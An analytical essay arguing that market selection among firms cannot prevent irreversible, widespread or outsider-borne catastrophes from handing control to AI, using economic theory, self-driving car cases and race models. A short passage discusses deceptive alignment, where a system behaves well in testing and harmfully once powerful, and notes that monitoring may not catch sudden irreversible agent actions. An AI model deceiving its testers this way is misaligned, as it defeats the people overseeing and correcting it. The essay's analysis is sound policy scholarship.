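# Why market punishment of firms cannot guard against irreversible catastrophe from delegating control to AI

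## What the argument says and the ideas it needs

Companies are handing more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Delegation here means letting an AI system make decisions or take actions with less human checking. About 20% of enterprises in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, according to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), an EconoTimes news report on European Central Bank research. The bank's researchers also cited data from the AI company Anthropic showing that automation on its chatbot site, Claude.ai, rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August. This suggests that users were starting to let the system carry out some tasks on its own.

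The argument is that the market punishes a firm only after a loss has occurred, so it gives no protection against a failure from which society cannot recover, or one that strikes a whole civilization. Market punishment also does little about a failure whose losses fall mostly on outsiders. People often find it reassuring because they expect a firm that trusts its software too far to lose money and then shrink or close, while more careful rivals win its customers.

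The failure of HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, roughly fits the reassurance about market punishment. In December 2013 HanMag entered thousands of erroneous trades in options on the Kospi share index and lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, on equity capital of 20 billion won (Song, 2014, *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*). Song blames a malfunctioning trading algorithm, and Korea's Financial Services Commission treated the case as a system error in algorithmic trading in its *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014). But a later Korean news article, Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*, describes an employee who placed orders at abnormal prices by mistake. Both could be true if a person mistyped a value and the software then traded on it. HanMag went bankrupt, and the Korean options market carried on without it. The exchange also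 gained better safeguards, including a price limit on orders and a "kill switch" for cancelling erroneous ones.

Suppose that most firms run on the same AI system, and that its failure takes down payments, electricity and communications everywhere. Careful firms stop along with careless ones, and no unharmed rival is left to take over their customers. Firms already depend on shared systems. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies within about a week in November 2026. The US government saw no sign that the latest outages were linked, and the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The failures were recoverable, but the Microsoft outage interrupted email and other workplace tools around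 the world, and customers' own good practice did not protect them.

### How profit and loss select among firms

Firm-level selection is the process by which firms that lose money shrink or close, while firms that profit grow and other firms copy them. The economist Armen Alchian gave an influential account of it in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He started from the premise that managers cannot really maximize profit because they cannot foresee the results of their choices. Each choice has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different choices overlap. A manager can prefer one range to another but cannot know which choice will be most profitable.

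Alchian answered that the market selects firms by their results, so those that realize profits survive and those that suffer losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, only the people on that road are still travelling. An observer might credit them with foresight, though they were merely lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes too, even though no traveller has changed course.

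Imitation speeds this up. Managers who cannot work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and Alchian thought that many business conventions, such as standard markups and accounting ratios, began this way. The economist Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that a business prospers and gains the means to expand if it acts as a well-informed profit-seeker would, whether from habit, chance or any other reason. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more.

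This theory is fairly encouraging when applied to delegation. A firm might require a person to approve every large payment only because its founder distrusted computers. If the rule prevents expensive errors, the firm outlasts its competitors and others adopt the rule, even if nobody in the industry understands why it works.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Take 500 careful firms and 500 careless ones, and let software failures close 1% of the careful firms and 5% of the careless firms each year. After 20 years about 409 careful and 179 careless firms remain, so the careful share has risen from 50% to about 70%. (This leaves out how fast the careless firms grow before they fail, which could reverse the result.)

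In Alchian's theory, a firm's success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A market can therefore select the safest firms on offer while all of them remain unsafe. Luck also matters, which Alchian illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is brought back to level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long record of survival is thus weak evidence of good judgment unless one knows how many players started and what risks they took. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely it is that profits go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. This makes it hard to infer from a firm's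 profits that its use of AI is safe, especially when losses are heavy-tailed, because rare events then account for much of the total.

### Four conditions for selection to work

Alchian wrote about markets in general and did not list the requirements for a market to eliminate dangerous practices, but we can infer four from the mechanism he described.

Market punishment needs repeated trials. In the invented example, the careful firms' share is only 51% after one year, and the rest of the gain takes another 19 rounds. Alchian expected new conditions to change which firms dominate only if those conditions lasted a long time. He also pointed out that managers can learn by trial and error only if they can classify each trial as a success or a failure. When the environment keeps changing, "trial and error becomes survival or death", because a manager cannot compare one result with another.

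Selection also requires survivors, because it improves an industry by leaving firms with better practices to grow and serve as models. If none of the roads out of Chicago had a petrol station, all the travellers would be stranded and there would be no correct route to observe.

The third condition is that losses reach the decision-maker. A firm's survival in the market depends on its own profits and losses, so it is not affected by costs that fall only on others, which economists call externalities. Suppose that outsiders pay for all the additional failures of the careless firms in the example. Both groups then close at 1% a year, leaving 409 firms in each after 20 years, so the market has not selected against carelessness.

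In real cases, firms tend to pay part of the cost of their errors. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, bore much of the cost of an error on August 1, 2012. Its order router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013). Before the market opened that day, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but the firm did not act on them. Knight survived because investors supplied $400 million within days, the kind of outside help that Friedman had in mind. In return, the investors received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million common shares, which diluted the existing owners' stakes (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

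HanMag's owners lost their firm, but they could not cover a loss more than twice its capital. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that all members of the exchange's derivatives platform lost part of their contributions to its default fund, a reserve for cases in which a member cannot settle its trades. The exchange later won a long court case to get the money back, but by Bizhankook's account it received 3.4 billion of the 41.1 billion won it was owed, about 8%. Even in this clear case of a market removing a careless firm, other firms covered most of the loss.

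The last condition is that losses differ between careful and careless firms. After 20 years, the example has 409 careful firms and 179 careless ones. If a shared failure closes 30% of each group, the careful share is still about 70%. The industry has lost many firms, but selection has not moved it closer to good practice.

Recent research suggests that shared failures of this kind are a practical concern. A study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that firms using several AI providers can still fail at the same moment, because systems that look independent often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions (summarized in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across whole industries. European Central Bank researchers take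 a similar view of banks and asset managers, which can face common risks even when they use AI for different tasks, as EconoTimes reported. A manager who buys from two suppliers as a precaution may therefore get less protection than expected. A firm with good manual backups should still come through a shared outage better than a firm without them, but the gap between the two may be smaller than it looks in normal times.

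### Three kinds of failure

The argument concerns three kinds of failure, each of which breaks at least one of these conditions.

- **Unrecoverable failure.** An irreversible catastrophe is a very large loss after which society cannot return to its earlier condition or range of choices. It breaks the condition of repeated trials, because society gets no second attempt from the same starting point.
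- **Civilization-scale failure.** This strikes the population as a whole, or systems on which practically everyone depends. It breaks the condition that there be survivors, since no unharmed group of firms remains to expand and be copied. Where firms do survive, it can still wipe out the difference in losses between careful and careless ones.
- **Failure borne by third parties.** Third-party harm is harm to people who are neither owners, workers nor customers of the firm that caused it. It breaks the condition that losses reach the decision-maker.

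People worried about AI often have in mind harm that is permanent, widespread and borne by outsiders, but these three features can occur separately. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew part of this distinction by classifying risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). A worldwide recession is global in scope but "endurable", because humanity can recover from it. A genocide that destroys a people is local in scope but "terminal". Harm to outsiders can occur whatever the scope or intensity. The brokers who paid for HanMag's mistake were outsiders, and their losses were neither permanent nor widespread.

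Market selection among firms depends on bankruptcy being terminal for the firm but survivable for everyone else.

Bostrom wrote about risks that are both global and terminal. He called them existential risks and defined them as threats that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His paper was an early source for the general point that trial and error doesn't work for such risks. People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from the experience. Their attitudes to risk developed through repeated disasters, such as car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and wars, that left enough survivors to learn from them. With an existential risk, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

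Bostrom's first man-made example was the test of the first atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The worry was groundless, but had it been correct, nobody could have used the result to design a safer second test. He also gave an economic reason for concern. Reducing an existential risk is a global public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so markets may supply too little of it.

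He did include a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible disasters, but he was not writing about competition between firms, so applying his point to them requires a further inference. That inference is small when a company's AI failure would be existential, and larger for lesser catastrophes. If a failure permanently damaged one country's institutions, firms and governments elsewhere could still learn from it. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on how large the failure is and who is left to observe it.

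Some people think the market can manage the danger after all, and others think society can deal with it in other ways. Defenders of market discipline expect small failures, such as those of self-driving car firms, to act as warning shots, meaning limited AI failures that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. Supporters of ex post liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, think the prospect of damages and the price of insurance can make firms take account of a catastrophe in advance. Some firms, however, are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full damages they could owe. Advocates of ex ante regulation want rules, tests or approvals that apply before harm occurs. Others hope for vicarious learning, in which people change their practice because of someone else's failure or near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not).

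## The view that market punishment and early failures protect society

People who trust market discipline to keep society safe usually point to early failures as well as bankruptcy. They argue that unreliable AI systems fail early, on tasks where failure does little harm, and that firms which ignore the evidence lose business before anyone trusts them with something important. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread and stayed under human control. They expect market forces to be the main reason that people keep control of AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to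 make business sense". They present this as the median outcome and exclude military AI.

### Minor tasks before consequential ones

On this view, a system has to work reliably in less critical settings long before an organization lets it make consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so no one would ever put a machine with this flaw in charge of a factory.

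This argument improves on the simple bankruptcy story because early failures provide the repeated trials that selection needs, at low stakes. A firm may correct a bad practice after a customer returns one robot, and survive to build a better one.

Self-driving cars are the main example. Developers let the cars drive in slightly more realistic conditions, collected data, improved the software and repeated the process. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how much they could expand each round of testing. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar process in a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still rely on simple statistical methods from decades ago. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety already slows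 the adoption of AI in consequential work, though they add that regulation often enforces the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a flawed medical tool to explain why adoption is slow, but the tool had passed its early tests and reached patients anyway. Epic, a US health-records company, built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could partly rely on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Good results on an easier task are informative about a harder one only if the two tasks are similar in the ways that matter.

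Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power, is a more worrying possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defenses outside the model. They may be right, but investigators would have to do this work. Customers who are happy with a product will not discover the deception by using it, so the market does little to expose it.

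### Four self-driving companies

The essay's main evidence about competition is a comparison of four companies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alphabet's Waymo had a reputation for cautious deployment and voluntary openness, and had the best safety results. General Motors' Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse results. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. By April 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that market success had been strongly correlated with safety, and that they thought the relationship was causal.

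Uber's position has hardly changed since. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and in December 2020 the company agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora. Since October 2023 Uber has offered rides in Waymo's cars through its app, at first only in Phoenix.

Cruise's decline began in October 2023, as Slotkin recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. A hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its driverless permits, the chief executive and several other leaders resigned, and Cruise eventually agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors wound the company down. (When it stopped funding the robotaxis in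 December 2024, General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.)

Tesla, by contrast, has expanded. On September 3, 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The case file, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries and gives the fleet size as about 1,000 vehicles. Slotkin points out that Tesla does not publish the detailed figures needed for a fair comparison with Waymo. The market has not punished Tesla's approach so far, and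 outsiders cannot really tell whether the approach deserves punishment.

Waymo is still the leader, with service in 15 US metropolitan areas. Over more than 220 million miles, its cars have had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. These are Waymo's own figures, although Slotkin notes that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June to fix their software. By then, its cars had entered such areas at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after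 cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). Freeway service resumed later in the year, but Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 19 it filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It was still working on a remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes, and said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars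 Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

I would expect a defender of the market view to be fairly pleased with this record.

The fault appeared in events that hurt nobody, and the company withdrew the service more than once. But the first repair did not work, and even the most careful of the four firms needed several attempts to correct a fault it already knew about. A first repair may also have failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA is examining a 2025 software update because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, as Claims Journal also reports.

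### How much of this is market selection

Narayanan and Kapoor also credit regulators with a "small but helpful" role, mostly oversight, standards and evidence gathering, backed by the threat of revoking a company's license. Yet they think the loss of its license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. Both can be true if a regulator has few rules and one very effective threat, but then the threat deserves much of the credit.

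The woman the Cruise car dragged was a pedestrian, so her injury was third-party harm. Cruise's passengers were unhurt and could have kept riding. California turned her injury into a loss for the firm by suspending its permits, and only then did the owner have to decide whether the business was worth saving. In Waymo's case, the state acted on near misses, before customers had any crash to react to. Market pressure may explain why Waymo also stopped freeway rides in places where California has no authority, since a serious crash in Phoenix would damage its reputation everywhere.

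Four companies are also a small sample. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has had a very rich parent company ever since. Money makes it easier to wait, test and survive a bad year, so it could explain both Waymo's caution and its success. A better test would compare a careful firm that is short of money with a careless one that has plenty. Tesla is closest to the second kind, but its outcome is not yet known.

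Narayanan and Kapoor also write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, listing US garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could push the costs of poor safety onto others, while consumers and workers had trouble judging the danger. The races ended once regulation made companies bear the costs through inspections, liability or labelling. On this account, the rules determine which practices the market rewards, and before the reforms it often rewarded dangerous ones.

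They see a similar pressure in delegation itself. If a person must approve every action of an AI system, most of the benefit of automation disappears. They expect that the approval will become a rubber stamp or that a less safe competitor will win. They prefer cheaper controls, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what a system can access. These may well be enough for most business uses. Still, their point about human approval means that competition can remove a safeguard because it is expensive, without any test of whether it was needed.

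Narayanan and Kapoor thus defend market selection inside a legal framework, and they returned to government intervention in a 2026 essay. They also acknowledge a limit to market protection. A company could be so big and powerful that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic loss of data. They respond that society should avoid such concentrations of power and prepare to withstand shocks, which is sensible advice but does not rely on market punishment.

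### Social media and hard attribution

Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of a market that did not correct itself. The recommendation algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and many people blame them for social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, while competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. Regulators were also slow to act.

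Narayanan and Kapoor explain the contrast with cars mainly by attribution, the ability to trace a harm to the product that caused it. When a robotaxi drives into a construction zone, everyone knows whose car it is, and someone has probably filmed it. But if a teenager becomes depressed after three years on four different apps, during which she also changed schools and slept badly, nobody can say with confidence which company is responsible, if any. They describe even the research as inconclusive and contested. They add that people have had over a century to develop expectations about transport safety, and that in the early decades of the car few thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

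Market selection was strong in social media. Companies could measure within hours whether a change to the feed kept people watching, and they could copy whatever worked. But this feedback concerned attention and revenue, while evidence about harm was slow and disputed. Much delegation to AI could have the same problem. A trading program's bad orders show up in the firm's logs and losses, but when a hiring program wrongly rejects good applicants, the employer never meets them and they never learn why they were turned down.

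### Share prices and shared fate

Two further arguments try to show that firms care about distant or enormous losses before they happen.

On this view, share prices give companies a reason to look beyond the next quarter. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price today depends on what investors expect the company to earn many years from now. If investors discount the future at 5% a year, a certain loss of $10 billion in ten years lowers the company's value today by about $6.1 billion. A founder who plans to sell next year therefore has a reason to avoid that loss, just as a farmer about to retire has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because buyers would pay less for the farm. A politician about to leave office has no comparable asset to sell.

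Investors can mark down a company's shares before a disaster happens, which partly answers the objection that markets react only after the event. But they have to foresee the loss, and it has to fall on the company. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $50 billion, while the expected loss to the owners is at most $500 million, or 1% of that. Extinction is even harder to price. A trader who foresaw it could bet against the shares but would not live to collect, so traders have little to gain by correcting a price that ignores the danger.

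According to the shared-fate argument, AI developers would themselves die in an extinction, along with their families and shareholders, whereas the owners of a factory that pollutes a river can live upstream. Even a selfish developer would therefore not release a system they knew would kill everyone. Developers could still release one out of ignorance, which is a separate problem from indifference. If they misjudge a danger that threatens them too, fining them for harm to others may change little, and research into the danger may do more.

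The argument that developers will avoid a catastrophe because it would kill them too fails when the risk is small but not negligible. If releasing a system would earn its founder $100 million and carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction, the founder faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, which some people would accept for that much money. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, so almost all of the danger is still an externality. Competition makes this worse, because a founder who expects a rival to release a similar system gives up the money by holding back and is barely any safer. The argument also does not apply to a catastrophe that developers could expect to survive, such as the collapse of institutions in a country where none of them live.

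### Wildavsky on trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to bounce back. He opposed what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try anything new until it has been shown to be safe.

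Wildavsky thought this demand would often make people less safe. People learn about many dangers only by using a technology, and the same technology usually brings both dangers and protection, so stopping it also removes the protection. If Waymo's crash figures are right, for example, a regulator who had kept its cars off all roads until they could recognize every closed lane would have prevented some alarming rides, but more people would have been seriously injured.

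He also worried that money spent on preventing a predicted danger is wasted if the danger never comes, whereas wealth, knowledge and skilled people are useful against dangers that nobody predicted. He still thought prevention made sense where people could predict a serious danger well and knew what to do about it, but he thought this was often not the case with new technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly doubt that anyone can reliably establish the risks of AI before deployment, and they favor resilience through measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

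Wildavsky recommended trial and error on the condition that the errors be small, as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. When many people run separate trials in small steps, each mistake stays limited and others can learn from it. The case for resilience therefore does not extend to a trial that could destroy whatever is supposed to recover.

Whether delegation meets this condition depends on how firms go about it. A thousand companies trying different systems on different tasks are running a thousand small trials. If they all install the same model update on the same night, they are running one large trial, even though each manager sees only a small change. Waymo's recalls are a smaller example, since a shared software fault put its whole fleet under recall.

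### What the view needs to be true

Failures have to arrive roughly in order of size, with small ones appearing before a system can do great damage. The small failures must also come from the same weakness as the large one, or fixing them will not prevent it. The robot that steals paperclips is reassuring because its flaw is visible on a trip to the store. A flaw that appears only when a system has wide powers, or when thousands of copies interact, would get through the minor tasks unnoticed. (How often small failures really do come first is an empirical matter, and the evidence is mixed.)

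People must also be able to attribute a failure to the system and the firm that caused it. Otherwise customers do not know which firm to leave, investors which shares to sell, or other firms which practice to drop. Failures are easy to attribute with cars but hard to attribute with social media.

Finally, people need enough time between the warning and the catastrophe to act. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 and was still working on a remedy for closed lanes in late November. A six-month wait is tolerable when it means that passengers take slower roads, but it would be much less tolerable if the fault were in a system that banks and power companies could not switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that adoption could happen faster than regulators can respond. In April 2025 they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the speed of adoption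 as a key figure to watch.

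## The view that market punishment comes too late

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to act between a warning and a catastrophe. Critics of market discipline think the worst failures might leave no time to act, and that until one happened, competition would favor the firms taking the risk.

1. A market acts against a dangerous practice through losses. Firms that use the practice lose money, and then they shrink, close or change.
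2. This removes the practice only if the loss costs careless firms more than careful ones and leaves some firms standing.
3. Handing more control to AI usually saves money until something goes wrong, so firms that delegate more tend to grow faster in the meantime.
4. Some failures of delegated AI could be irreversible, strike everyone at once or fall mainly on outsiders.
5. Market punishment therefore does not protect society from those failures, and competition may make them more likely by enlarging the firms that take the risk.

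The argument does not imply that a catastrophe is likely, or that a regulator would foresee one better than a manager. A critic could also deny that markets always react only after losses occur, since share prices respond to expected losses. The claim that delegation benefits firms has exceptions. Waymo, for example, has been more careful than its rivals and is ahead of them.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. They put the chance at 16.6% for competitive races between AI developers or states. But the survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and society could recover from that, so these numbers are not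 estimates of irreversible catastrophe.

### Why losses do not correct these failures

Suppose an AI system that runs a country's land registry overwrites the records and all the backups. The government can fire the supplier the next morning, and other countries will probably avoid it. This market response punishes the right firm, but it doesn't restore the records, and many people in that country can no longer prove that they own their homes. If the failure is extinction, no other country is left to learn from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about advanced AI, and Bostrom made it about existential risks in general.

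The theory of machine learning has a similar gap. Nearly all of it assumes that a learner can recover from any error, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), yet a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper proposes an AI agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks a human mentor what to do. This works only if there is a mentor who already knows the danger.

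The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that the case for precaution against rare catastrophes rests more on people's inability to learn from experience than on uncertainty. Societies can learn over time to manage a shared fishery, but they get no practice with a disaster that happens once. He also warns that careless precaution can create catastrophic risks of its own.

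Faster detection may not help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers an AI agent that can take an irreversible step in an instant. If such steps occur at a constant rate Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−ΛT). Monitoring does not change this probability, because nobody has time to react between the step and the damage. Taking the action away from the agent or building in a delay before it takes effect does help. This result follows almost directly from assuming that monitoring cannot affect the rate. In practice, monitors might catch an agent while it is still preparing, so the result is strongest for sudden errors.

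Sensible firms may all make the same bet and fail together. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) models entrepreneurs who repeatedly choose between two technologies. One of them is usually right, and the market eliminates whoever chooses wrongly. Entrepreneurs who want the best odds of survival therefore pick the usual winner every time. They prosper together until the rare occasion when the other technology is right, and then they all disappear at once. Some of the less consistent entrepreneurs survive because they happened to choose differently. The market in the model recovers, but a civilization-scale failure might leave nobody who had bet the other way.

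When the harm falls on outsiders, the firm survives, and the problem is its incentives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a company deciding how many AI agents to use and how thoroughly to check their work. The company weighs revenue against the costs of computing, checking and any liability it actually faces, so it ignores any risk beyond that liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

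### Volkswagen and Boeing

Some companies survive after their misconduct becomes public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, give two examples in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management played down known flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system, which caused two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think the misconduct came from pressure to bring good products to market sooner and more cheaply, and that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive.

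Two examples are enough to refute the idea that markets always remove reckless firms, but not to show how often markets fail to. Yudkowsky and Soares chose companies that survived, and they give no sales or market-share figures. They could have chosen Takata, a Japanese company that went bankrupt in 2017 after its airbags killed drivers. The two companies they chose also fared differently. Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, the year after the scandal broke. Boeing delivered fewer airliners than Airbus in every year from 2019 to 2024, although the pandemic and production problems were partly responsible.

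Who the victims were might explain some of this difference. Boeing's passengers were customers of the airlines that buy its planes, and airlines care a great deal about crashes. Volkswagen deceived its buyers, but most of the people who breathed the extra fumes had no dealings with the company.

Research on pollution supports this explanation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined what happened to the share prices of US companies that broke environmental laws. It covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so investors did not seem to expect customers to leave as well. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis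 with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. An earlier paper, *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001), found no significant overall response in share prices and concluded that markets punish firms only for harming customers or suppliers.

This is better evidence than two famous scandals because the researchers did not choose the companies based on what happened to them. It suggests that when a company harms outsiders, the market usually adds little to whatever penalty the law imposes. Still, most violations of environmental law are far smaller than a catastrophe, and customers might react more strongly to a company that had poisoned a whole city.

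### Two firms growing at different rates

A market can reward carelessness right up to a catastrophe. In an invented example, two firms start at the same size. One checks its AI systems' decisions and grows 15% a year, while the other skips most of the checks and grows 20%. After 20 years the careful firm is about 16 times its original size and the careless firm about 38 times, so the careless firm makes up 70% of their combined size.

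Suppose that carelessness also carries a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends both firms. The chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe. Yet anyone who is still around to examine the record finds two healthy firms, with the careless one more than twice as large. The record would look the same if the risk were zero. (What a long record of survival can show about risk is a separate problem.)

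The table shows what happens when the loss changes. The shares are for the combined size of a large number of such pairs.

| Yearly risk from carelessness | Careless firms' share after 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| 1% chance that both firms end | 70% if no catastrophe has happened |
| 1% chance that both firms lose half their size | 70% |
| 1% chance that only the careless firm ends | 66% |
| 5% chance that only the careless firm ends | 46% |
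| 10% chance that only the careless firm ends | 22% |

Careless firms still win when they alone bear a 1% risk of ruin, because five extra points of growth every year outweigh the firms lost to a rare disaster. Selection starts to favor caution only when the yearly risk exceeds about 4.2%, since 1.20 × (1 − 0.042) is roughly 1.15. Making firms bear their own losses is therefore necessary for selection to work, but not enough when the losses are rare.

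If the loss is shared but recoverable, market selection still doesn't favor the careful firm, because both firms shrink by half and the careless firm keeps its 70% share. But people survive to investigate, and they could change the law or refuse to buy from the careless firm. Any improvement comes from what they learn, and they might draw the wrong lesson or none. If the recoverable loss fell only on the careless firm, it would have to happen about once every 12 years to cancel that firm's growth advantage.

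Suppose instead that the original catastrophe would still end both firms, but everyone knows about the 1% risk in advance. This knowledge helps only if somebody acts on it. The market would favor caution before anything went wrong if enough customers switched to make the careless firm grow more slowly than the careful one, but they may stay because the careless firm is cheaper. Its owner also has little reason to change, because a 1% risk reduces the firm's expected growth from 20% to 18.8%, still well above the careful firm's 15%.

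A loss that ends or halves both firms gives the careful one no relative advantage, because both shrink by the same proportion. The careful firm has given up five points of growth every year and is no better protected than its rival. Its restraint may have made the whole industry a little safer, but the rival gets the same benefit without giving up any growth.

### Races in which everyone shares the ruin

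The economist David Tan has studied what rational players do in this position. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. The system works as intended with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The leader then receives a prize worth V, apart from a share S that goes to the follower. If the system fails, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

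- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a loss.

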